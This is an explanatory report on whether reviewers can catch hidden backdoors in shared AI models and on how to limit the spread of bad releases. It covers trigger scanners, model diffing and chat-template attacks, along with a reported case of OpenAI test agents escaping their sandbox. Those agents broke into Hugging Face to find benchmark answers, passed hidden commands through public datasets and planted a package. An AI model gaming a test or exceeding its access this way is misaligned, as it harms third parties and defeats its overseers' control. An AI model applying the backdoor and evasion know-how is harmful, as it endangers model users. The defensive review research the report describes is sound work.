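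## Can review find a change that was built to hide?

A project with clear rules about who decides can still accept a harmful change, because an attacker can design the change to look harmless. People disagree about how well reviewers can detect such changes. Cryptographers have proved that nobody can detect certain backdoors, while other researchers have built tools that found most of the backdoors in their tests. Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of models and attackers.

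### What random tests can rule out

Suppose the maintainers of the 8-billion-parameter chat model try the Portuguese update on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use, and none of the answers is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers on such prompts is p, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)^3000

For p = 0.1%, this is about 5%, so the maintainers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. They can quickly estimate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of prompts.

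The bound is useful for accidents, though a service with a million messages a day could stay within it and still give as many as 1,000 harmful answers daily. It is almost useless for backdoors, because it covers only prompts like the ones in the sample. If a trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion, the chance that 3,000 prompts include it is 0.0003%. The maintainers would need to test about 3 billion prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. The attacker knows the trigger and can type it or put it on a web page that the model will read.

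### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a company that trains a model for a client can hide a backdoor in it that the client cannot detect. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company could secretly sell customers a way to get any loan approved, such as changing the last few digits of the amount they request.

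The proof compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. Someone with the key can change any input slightly and get the opposite decision. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two procedures' models apart noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the model, so trying every possible key doesn't qualify.

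How much the proof covers depends on what the bank can examine. If the bank can only send inputs to the model and read the answers, the proof applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), assuming only that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored model changes its decision when the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. Without the key, even someone who can query both the original model and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ.

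This is a serious problem for any review that compares the answers of two versions. But the maintainers of a shared model also have its weights, and might notice that part of the model only checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a dishonest trainer can hide tampering from reviewers who have the weights and the training data, if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, as cryptographers believe. The trainer uses the agreed program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. This result covers far fewer models. It applies to a method called random Fourier features and to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights.

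In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the proofs to more realistic networks with many layers. Even unlimited computing power would barely help someone tell their backdoored model from an honest one by its weights. The result doesn't cover ordinary chat models, because it requires a network whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input, whose later layers roughly preserve distances, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

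In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) took standard image classifiers that others had trained and hid a small, structured change to the weights under random noise. They proved that telling the result from a clean model with similar noise is as hard as a known hard problem. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0.

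A maintainer with the original classifier would be in a better position than this result suggests. The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, not the original. The maintainer could see that someone had added noise to the weights and ask why. The backdoored models were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which an ordinary test could reveal. But a contributor who claimed to have retrained the model would have an innocent explanation for changing the weights.

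Undetectability is harder to prove for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an extension to some language models, but it relies on an extremely slow cryptographic technique and requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Another construction gives a language model a backdoor that nobody can trigger without the key, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the backdoor isn't fully undetectable to someone who can read the weights. These results show that no detector can work on every kind of model, provided the cryptographic assumptions hold. None of them shows that an attacker could plant a provably undetectable backdoor in an ordinary chat model.

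An attacker who can only supply training data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered backdoors in which the model learns the secret rule for which prompts are triggers only through the answers attached to training examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. Kaneko found no exception in experiments on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

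This gives maintainers a reason to accept data instead of weights and to choose the random numbers for training themselves, because an attacker then can't use the weights or the random numbers to hide a rule. Submitted data can still be unsafe, because Kaneko's proof excludes attackers who design the training prompts around a secret key. The proof also assumes that the defender already has examples of prompts that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a reviewer of a new pull request usually has none that do.

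### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to handwashing, which people do without checking which germs are on their hands.

Their simplest example is a program that does addition but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock's wraps around at 12, and the user wants 7 + 5. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks for three others:

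7 + 30 = 37

5 − 30 = 75, after wrapping around

37 + 75 = 12, after wrapping around

Each answer is right 85% of the time, so all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 7 + 5 would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks for it directly.

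Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. They call this preliminary evidence that the idea could help with real models. It is hard to see how it would work for a chat model, because nobody knows how to split a question about drug doses into random questions and recover the answer from the replies.

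For language models, defenders have to use methods without such proofs. The obvious one is to train the model further on clean examples, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. It also reports that a more specialized method did better in tests, without knowledge of the trigger. The method disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. A maintainer could apply this method to every contribution as a precaution, but would then have to test the resulting model for regressions.

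### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Microsoft has built a scanner that searches for backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, designed it around the tendency of language models to memorize the examples that taught them a backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, which often repeats training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings.
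2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. A trigger tends to make the output unusually predictable and very different from the normal answer. The model also processes the trigger's words largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

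The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models in which the trigger produced a fixed hateful sentence, and five of the six in which the trigger produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

But thirteen is a small sample, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, by the same reasoning as for the 3,000 prompts. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 30,000 false alarms in a scan of all 3 million models on Hugging Face. False alarms matter less to a maintainer reviewing one pull request, who can investigate an alarm by hand.

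The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In some models, fragments of it were enough to set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers in two backdoored chat models. This makes the search easier, because many different inputs can reveal the backdoor.

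None of the models in Microsoft's test had been trained to defeat the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, and that they mostly tested fixed phrases, while a real trigger might vary with the context. The last step also needs a way to score the change in behavior. The researchers used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model quietly give bad medical advice would probably need a third, which the maintainers would have to devise.

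Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. For example, a model might misbehave whenever a conversation suggests that the year is 2028, regardless of the exact words. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A reviewer may still be able to find phrases that resemble a hidden trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but a reviewer could use them to narrow the search for the trigger.

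Researchers can recognize a trigger's effects inside a model much more easily once they know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The models' internal activity distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But turning off the parts that responded to the trigger rarely stopped the models from switching languages, so a maintainer who finds such a part can't assume that deleting it will repair the model.

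### Comparing the new version with the old

Unlike someone who downloads an unfamiliar model, maintainers can compare a changed model with the version before the change. Programmers reviewing an update usually read only the lines that differ. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents model diffing as a way to do the same for models, by comparing what happens inside the two versions as they process the same text.

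The clearest test so far is *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). Applied to the Portuguese update, the procedure would go like this:

1. The maintainers run both versions on 10,000 random pieces of web text that have nothing to do with the update.
2. For the first five tokens of each text, they record the activations in the middle layer. These are the numbers that the layer passes on to the next one.
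3. They subtract the old version's activations from the new version's, and average the differences over all the texts.
4. They translate the average difference into words by finding the tokens the model associates with it.
5. They also add a magnified copy of the difference to the new version's activations while it answers ordinary questions. This exaggerates whatever the training changed.

The subtraction removes what the two versions have in common. If the activations for one token are (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) in the old version and (0.2, 1.9, −0.5) in the new one, the difference is (0, 0.9, 0). Averaging then cancels differences that depend on the particular text and leaves what the training added everywhere. Without the old version, a reviewer would see only (0.2, 1.9, −0.5) and could not tell that 1.9 was unusual.

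The translated words should match the contributor's stated purpose. Portuguese words would be reassuring. If the words were about opioids instead, the maintainers could write ordinary tests about opioids, which they might never have thought of otherwise.

Minder and colleagues used 33 altered models, based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights. The alterations included false facts, bad medical advice and a secret word. An AI agent received the results of the comparison and could ask both versions five questions. It identified the general purpose of the training for 30 of the 33 models. Agents without the comparison did so for only 39% of the models, even with 50 questions.

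One of the 33 was a model from the research on subliminal learning that favored cats in its answers, though it was trained only on lists of numbers. The comparison still ranked the word "cat" near the top of its list, so model diffing can catch at least some changes that a review of the data would miss.

These models were unusually easy cases because each had been trained on a single narrow subject. The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. With equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. The kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. An attacker could therefore hide a change by mixing in ordinary text, although in some models this also made the false facts less effective. Honest contributors may mix in ordinary text too, so a lack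 of traces doesn't show that a contributor is hiding something or that the change is safe.

Newer methods do better on the same kind of test. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each possible next token. For example, the new version may choose the same word as the old one but give "opioid" a slightly higher probability, even in text about gardening. Counting which tokens rise most often can reveal the subject of the training. This approach significantly outperformed the activation method on its own benchmark and succeeded in some harder cases where that method had failed.

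A small project may not need to look inside the model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model describe systematic differences between two versions' behavior. This worked about as well as a method based on the models' internal features. But the language model's comparison can only reveal differences that appear in the answers, so it would miss a backdoor that stayed inactive throughout.

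Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *AuditBench* by training 56 models not to admit what they had learned. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or holding a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's behavior with various tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate a wide range of prompts. Models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it were easier to expose than models that had learned it from examples, and stronger training against confession made models harder to expose. A success rate measured on one kind of hidden behavior may therefore not apply to another.

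The table compares the tests that have clear overall results.

| Method | What researchers tested | Result | Did the models' makers try to defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | 47 backdoored and 13 clean language models | Caught 41; no false alarms | No |
| Activation differences, with an AI agent | 33 altered language models | Identified the purpose of 30; no clean models in the main comparison | No |
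| Three detectors for image classifiers | Nine combinations of model and image collection | Little better than guessing | Yes |

The results are much worse in the only row where the attackers set out to avoid detection. The models in that row were image classifiers, so the comparison isn't exact, but maintainers shouldn't expect a published success rate to hold against someone who has read the paper. The tools are still worth running because they can catch careless attackers and honest mistakes, and they force a skilled attacker to do more work.

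### Backdoors in chat templates

A change can be hidden outside the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the chat templates of 18 models. When a user's message contained a common polite phrase, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, it stayed within about 2 percentage points of normal.

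The 18 models came from seven families and had 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The researchers also tested three of them on four popular programs for running models. The attack worked about equally well on all four, which isn't surprising, since each program follows the template before the model processes anything. Hugging Face's security scans didn't flag the altered files. Mir2k's attack in November also relied on altered templates, so the danger wasn't just theoretical.

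Ordinary behavioral tests are no better at finding this backdoor than at finding one in the weights. Unless the user's message contains the trigger phrase, the altered template gives the model exactly the same input as the original. But a reviewer can read the template. The researchers' change added fewer than ten lines, including a condition that checked for the phrase. Someone reading those lines would see both the trigger and the hidden instruction.

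A maintainer can find a hidden change more easily by comparing the template line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. A program can do this automatically before anyone loads the model. The program will also flag legitimate changes, such as a company's own safety instructions, so somebody has to read the differences, which is possible when they are only a few lines of text.

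An attacker can make those lines harder to understand, for example by encoding the phrase or spreading the condition over several parts of the template. This could defeat a scanner that looks for familiar patterns. A human reviewer can simply reject any template that contains encoded text or a condition on the user's words unless the contributor can explain it. Reviewers can't apply a similar rule to weights, because no weight looks more in need of explanation than any other.

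Reviewing every template on a hub may also be manageable. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them. At ten minutes each, one person working full time could read them all in about 13 weeks. After that, the hub would need to check only new ones. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither had promised a fix when the paper came out.

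### Why safe parts can make an unsafe model

The template attack would pass a review that checked only the weights, since the weights were genuine. Other combinations can be harmful even if each part is harmless alone.

Suppose a chat model has an internal unit that stays off until its input exceeds 1, and that the model ignores safety instructions when the unit is on. One contributor's adapter raises the input by 0.6, and so does another's. Each adapter passes its tests because 0.6 isn't enough to turn the unit on. A user who loads both gets

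0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

and the unit turns on. This could happen by accident, or one person could submit both adapters under different names.

Averaging can have the opposite effect. If one model's training raises the input by 1.2 and another's doesn't change it, the average is 0.6 and the unit stays off. A merge can therefore disable a backdoor, but the maintainers can't count on this. If they give the first model 90% of the weight, the average is 1.08 and the backdoor works again. They couldn't predict the outcome by testing the models separately.

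Compression can also change a model's behavior. Suppose a safety filter adds 0.30 to a message's score for each of three warning signs, and blocks any message that scores 0.80 or more. A message with all three scores 0.90, so the filter blocks it. Now suppose someone compresses the filter by rounding each weight to the nearest 0.25. The same message scores

0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75

and gets through. Real compression usually uses finer steps, but it rounds billions of weights at once. Most of these errors roughly cancel out in an honest model. An attacker who knew the rounding rule could try to choose weights whose errors all push in the same direction, so that the full-size model passes every test and the compressed copy doesn't.

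A maintainer who tests only the original therefore hasn't tested what the many users of compressed copies run.

The trigger can even be fine-tuning that users do later, as in research that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites. Such a model could behave well in every test before release and turn harmful when a hospital trained it on its own notes. The paper also cites a backdoor triggered by several short pieces of text spread over a conversation, which a test with single messages would miss.

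Maintainers should test the model exactly as users will run it, after any merging and compression, with its chat template, system prompt and safety filter in place. They should run the trigger scanner and the comparison with the old version on the final weights too. If a project offers several compressed sizes, they should test each one as a separate model.

No project can test every combination. With 20 adapters, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in all. A project could publish a short list of combinations it has tested and warn users that the others are untested. To look for problems that appear after fine-tuning, the maintainers could briefly train copies of the new version on a few ordinary datasets and test those copies. That would catch a backdoor that almost any further training sets off, but not one that only a particular kind of data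 sets off.

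## Stop changes at the gate, or limit their spread?

No gate can test everything, so maintainers have to divide their effort between reviewing changes and limiting the damage when they approve a bad one. The expected damage from a change is roughly

chance that an approved change is harmful × number of users who receive it × harm to each user

Better review reduces the share of approved changes that are harmful, and a slower release reduces the number of users each harmful change reaches. Suppose 2% of approved changes are harmful and each change reaches 1,000,000 users. On average, each approval then exposes 20,000 users to harm. A much better review process might halve that to 10,000. Releasing the change to 1% of users first would instead cut it from 20,000 to 200, provided that somebody notices the harm before everyone else gets the change. Much of the dispute is about how often somebody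 does, and about whether maintainers can take back a file that people have already copied.

### How a change spreads

A merged change first reaches programs that automatically fetch the newest version. Companies then keep local copies, called mirrors, to avoid downloading the same file repeatedly. Volunteers compress the model for smaller computers, researchers fine-tune it, and developers build it into products. Ajibode and colleagues classified 15,287 releases of language-model variants and found that about 69.3% were compressed copies and 29.6% were fine-tuned versions.

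Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, 13 as compressed copies and five as fine-tuned versions. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tuned versions. The most downloaded model in the collection was a filter for explicit images, so a bad change to one safety filter could affect many products.

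Deleting the original stops new downloads from one repository but doesn't affect copies in other people's accounts or on their computers. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that other people had repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times. They had made about 1,800 compressed copies of 192 models from one publisher, huihui-ai. Some copies are on Ollama, which Hugging Face doesn't control. These models may be an extreme case, since people who want a model without refusals have good reason to keep a copy.

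Repairing the original doesn't repair most of its derivatives either. A fine-tuned model contains its own version of every weight, so its owner would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired base. Adapters are different because they load the base model separately. If the maintainers replace the faulty weights W with repaired weights W*, an adapter's users may automatically get

W* + BA

But the adapter's maker trained B and A to work with W, and probably nobody has tested them with W*.

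Models derived from a shared model can also inherit its backdoors, even if their owners fine-tune them on clean data. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in Qwen models survived fine-tuning on clean data, although the researchers had planted them by poisoning 25% or 50% of the earlier fine-tuning data.

Maintainers have to find derivatives before they can warn the owners. Laufer and colleagues relied on tags that name the model a publisher started from, but some publishers omit them. Researchers can also compare weights, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) points out that this closeness doesn't show which model came first. It also found that 99.41% of compressed models had no derivatives, so a search could focus on the full-size versions.

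*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) goes further and tries to rebuild whole lineage trees from the weights. The method assumes that no generation is missing. In a recall, a generation would often be missing because a company had kept it private or the hub had already deleted it.

### Pinning and waiting

Users can protect themselves from a bad update by pinning the version they have tested. The safest way is to give the loading software the identifier that the hub calculates for each saved change. A label such as "v2" is less reliable, since the maintainer can later attach it to different files. A pin would block a change like Mir2k's new chat templates, but it would also block repairs.

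Some users choose a middle course and wait a fixed time before adopting each update. Suppose a filter's maintainers release 50 updates a year. Five repair serious safety faults, and one introduces a new fault that somebody notices after a week. A user who always waits two weeks avoids one week with the new fault but spends 10 extra weeks (5 × 2) with faults the maintainers have already repaired. If all the faults are equally harmful, waiting does more harm than good. Waiting makes more sense if a bad update might steal passwords and the old faults are minor.

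Published repairs can also show attackers which weaknesses to try against people who haven't updated. A project could let urgent repairs skip the waiting period, but attackers would then describe their changes as urgent, much as Jia Tan pressed Linux distributions to adopt the new xz.

Waiting helps only if someone else finds the problem before the wait ends. Freund reported the xz backdoor five weeks after Jia Tan added the test files, so someone who waited two weeks could still have installed it. If everyone waited, nobody would be using the update in the meantime, so the delay would achieve very little.

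Pinning has another drawback for people who depend on a model. The maintainer may delete the old version, so careful users keep their own copy. The maintainer then can't withdraw that copy if it turns out to be harmful.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, maintainers give a change to a small group, watch for problems, and then extend it to more people. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 downloads a week and a fault takes a week to notice. A full release would put the fault in all 1,000,000 downloads, while a release limited to 1% of downloads would put it in 10,000. The table also covers a fault that nobody notices for a year.

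| Release plan | Downloads exposed if someone notices after a week | Downloads exposed if nobody notices for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1,000,000 | 52,000,000 |
| 1% for a week, then everyone | 10,000 | 51,010,000 |
| 1% for a week, 10% for a week, then everyone | 10,000 | 50,110,000 |

Staging also delays good changes. Under the slowest plan, users would still download the old version 1,890,000 times in the first two weeks. If the update fixes a dangerous fault, those users remain exposed to the fault.

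The example assumes that a fault takes a week to notice however few people have the update, but a smaller group may take much longer to find a rare fault. Suppose one download in 100,000 leads to a report. Then 10,000 downloads have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one. For a 95% chance, the maintainers would need about 300,000 downloads, which would take 30 weeks at a 1% rollout.

A staged release gives almost no protection against a dormant backdoor. The backdoor causes no trouble during the trial, so the maintainers receive no complaints and release the change to everyone. The attacker can wait until then to use the trigger. In the example, staging reduces exposure over a year by less than 4%. It gives researchers a little extra time to examine the weights, but they can't learn about the trigger from a small trial in which nobody uses it.

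Staging also does little when people want the harmful version. If an update accidentally removes a model's refusals, ordinary users can go back to the previous version, but someone who wants help with a crime needs only one copy of the new one. For such a change, 10,000 downloads might be almost as bad as a million, and only a review before release would help.

Maintainers of downloadable models have less control over a trial than companies that run their own models. A company can send 1% of its users' requests to the new version and monitor refusals, errors and complaints. A maintainer would probably put the new version on a separate branch and ask volunteers to try it. The volunteers might mostly be developers, who would be unlikely to notice if a filter started blocking nurses' questions.

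Monitoring takes staff time, and it can intrude on privacy if users must share their conversations. It also depends on measuring the right thing, which OpenAI did not do in its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### CrowdStrike's untested route

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On July 19, 2024, it sent out new detection rules that crashed Windows computers. The company released changes to the program's code in stages, but it didn't do so for these rules.

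CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes different release processes for code and detection rules. New code went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone, though customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules were configuration data, which CrowdStrike sent out separately after an automated check. Customers who had stayed behind on the code could still receive the faulty rules if they were running version 7.11 or later.

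CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of rule whose format had 21 fields, while the code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules released on July 19 required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The automated check had missed the problem because it also expected 21 values.

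CrowdStrike trusted the new rules partly because earlier rules of the same type had worked since March. That record was weak evidence, because none of the earlier rules had used the last field.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't received them yet, but it couldn't undo the crashes. It took until July 29, ten days later, for about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon to be back online.

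The company concluded that it should have released the rules in stages. It now releases them to successively larger test groups, observes the results after each stage, and can roll back rules that cause problems. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive new rules. With these changes, some customers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

Maintainers of AI models could easily make the same mistake with a word list, filter threshold or system prompt. These look like settings, so a project might exempt them from the checks it requires for new weights. A project should decide how cautiously to release a change based on what the change could do, not on the type of file.

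Still, CrowdStrike's failure would have been unusually easy to catch with a staged release. A crash is obvious, so even a short trial on a few computers would probably have revealed it. But a safety filter that starts missing threats in one language will keep running normally, and the people who notice may not know whom to tell.

### Taking back a bad change

Once somebody notices a fault, the quickest remedy is usually a rollback, which makes an earlier version official again. Programs that fetch the official version receive the earlier one the next time they check. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, even though it controlled the servers. A rollback also brings back old faults and removes any good changes merged since. In the earlier example of a filter that improved overall but got worse in one language, a rollback would help speakers of that language but make the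 filter worse for everyone else.

Revocation is meant to stop people from using copies they already have. The maintainers publish a list of hashes of harmful files, and software that loads models won't open any file whose hash is on it. This works only if the software checks the list. A compressed or fine-tuned copy has a different hash, so the maintainers would have to find and list every derivative. The people who run the list also gain the power to disable other people's products, which they could do by mistake or under political pressure.

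A public advisory warns people about a model and leaves them to decide whether to use it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for public uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in more than 5,000 open-source GitHub projects. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. Most of the threats the paper discusses involve code that runs when a program loads or uses the model.

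One flagged model, which detects sentiment in text, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 Hugging Face applications, and people had fine-tuned 24 other models from it.

These figures show that many projects refer to flagged models, but not that the warnings had no effect. Some projects may have stopped using a model after the warning, and some of the remaining references may be in code that nobody runs. But the figures could also be too low, because the researchers couldn't see private code and found derivatives through the same voluntary tags as Laufer and colleagues.

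Nguyen and colleagues also examined how 817 of the projects used the models in their code. None of the recurring patterns included checking where the model came from. Developers often relied on the loading software's default settings or turned off its protections. Developers whose programs download the model automatically are unlikely to see a warning on a web page. A default that blocks flagged models would probably do more, but it would also break working products whenever the database flagged a safe model.

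If maintainers publish a backdoor's trigger in an advisory, users can test their copies and search their records for it, but anyone can also use it against people who haven't replaced the model. The maintainers could publish the hashes and a corrected version first and reveal the trigger later, but the owners of derivatives would have to wait to find out whether theirs still respond to it.

### The hub as a control point

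Hugging Face is better placed than individual maintainers to coordinate this. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) called it a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many research groups and companies publish there. It can scan uploads, disable a repository and keep the history maintainers need to roll back a change. It also holds the tags that link models to their derivatives, so it could automatically notify the owners of all 146 Granite derivatives if IBM withdrew the original.

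*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that the hub's scanners look for malicious code rather than harmful behavior, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that hubs have no common standard for verifying models. A hub can't promise that the models it hosts will behave well, but it could reasonably promise to notify users of withdrawn versions, explain removals and let publishers appeal.

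Relying on one hub also means that a single break-in could affect many models. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems after escaping their isolated test environment. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills they were taking. OpenAI says in its technical report that two of its models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

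The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request there. Nobody merged it, but opening it triggered automated tests that ran the agents' code. An attack can succeed before any maintainer sees the pull request, so a project that automatically tests strangers' changes should do so on isolated machines without valuable credentials.

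Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, public datasets, or the applications that run on its site. It also checked its published software packages and found them clean. OpenAI's later report describes agents using public datasets to store stolen data and pass commands to one another, but it doesn't report any changes to public models.

This is only partly reassuring. The agents had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but an attacker who wanted to alter models could have used such credentials to try. Publishers' own signatures would then have helped users notice the changes.

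The agents also attacked a mirror inside OpenAI, getting it to store their own software package under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any program ran the substitute. A program that requested the trusted package by its hash would have rejected the substitute, but one that requested the package by name could have run it.

Nvidia agreed on September 3, 2026, to buy Hugging Face, which runs the hub, for about $12.9 billion. The purchase still needed regulators' approval as of December 4, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the plan was still on course.

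Nvidia promises the site will stay open to models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. Huang also says Nvidia can help improve the site's safety and model evaluation, which would be useful because scanning and tracing millions of models is expensive. But Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the site and calls itself the largest contributor. As the owner, it would set the rules for removing its own models and its competitors'.

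The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarizes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Publishers worried about this can put their models on several hubs, but they would then have to withdraw a bad version from each one.
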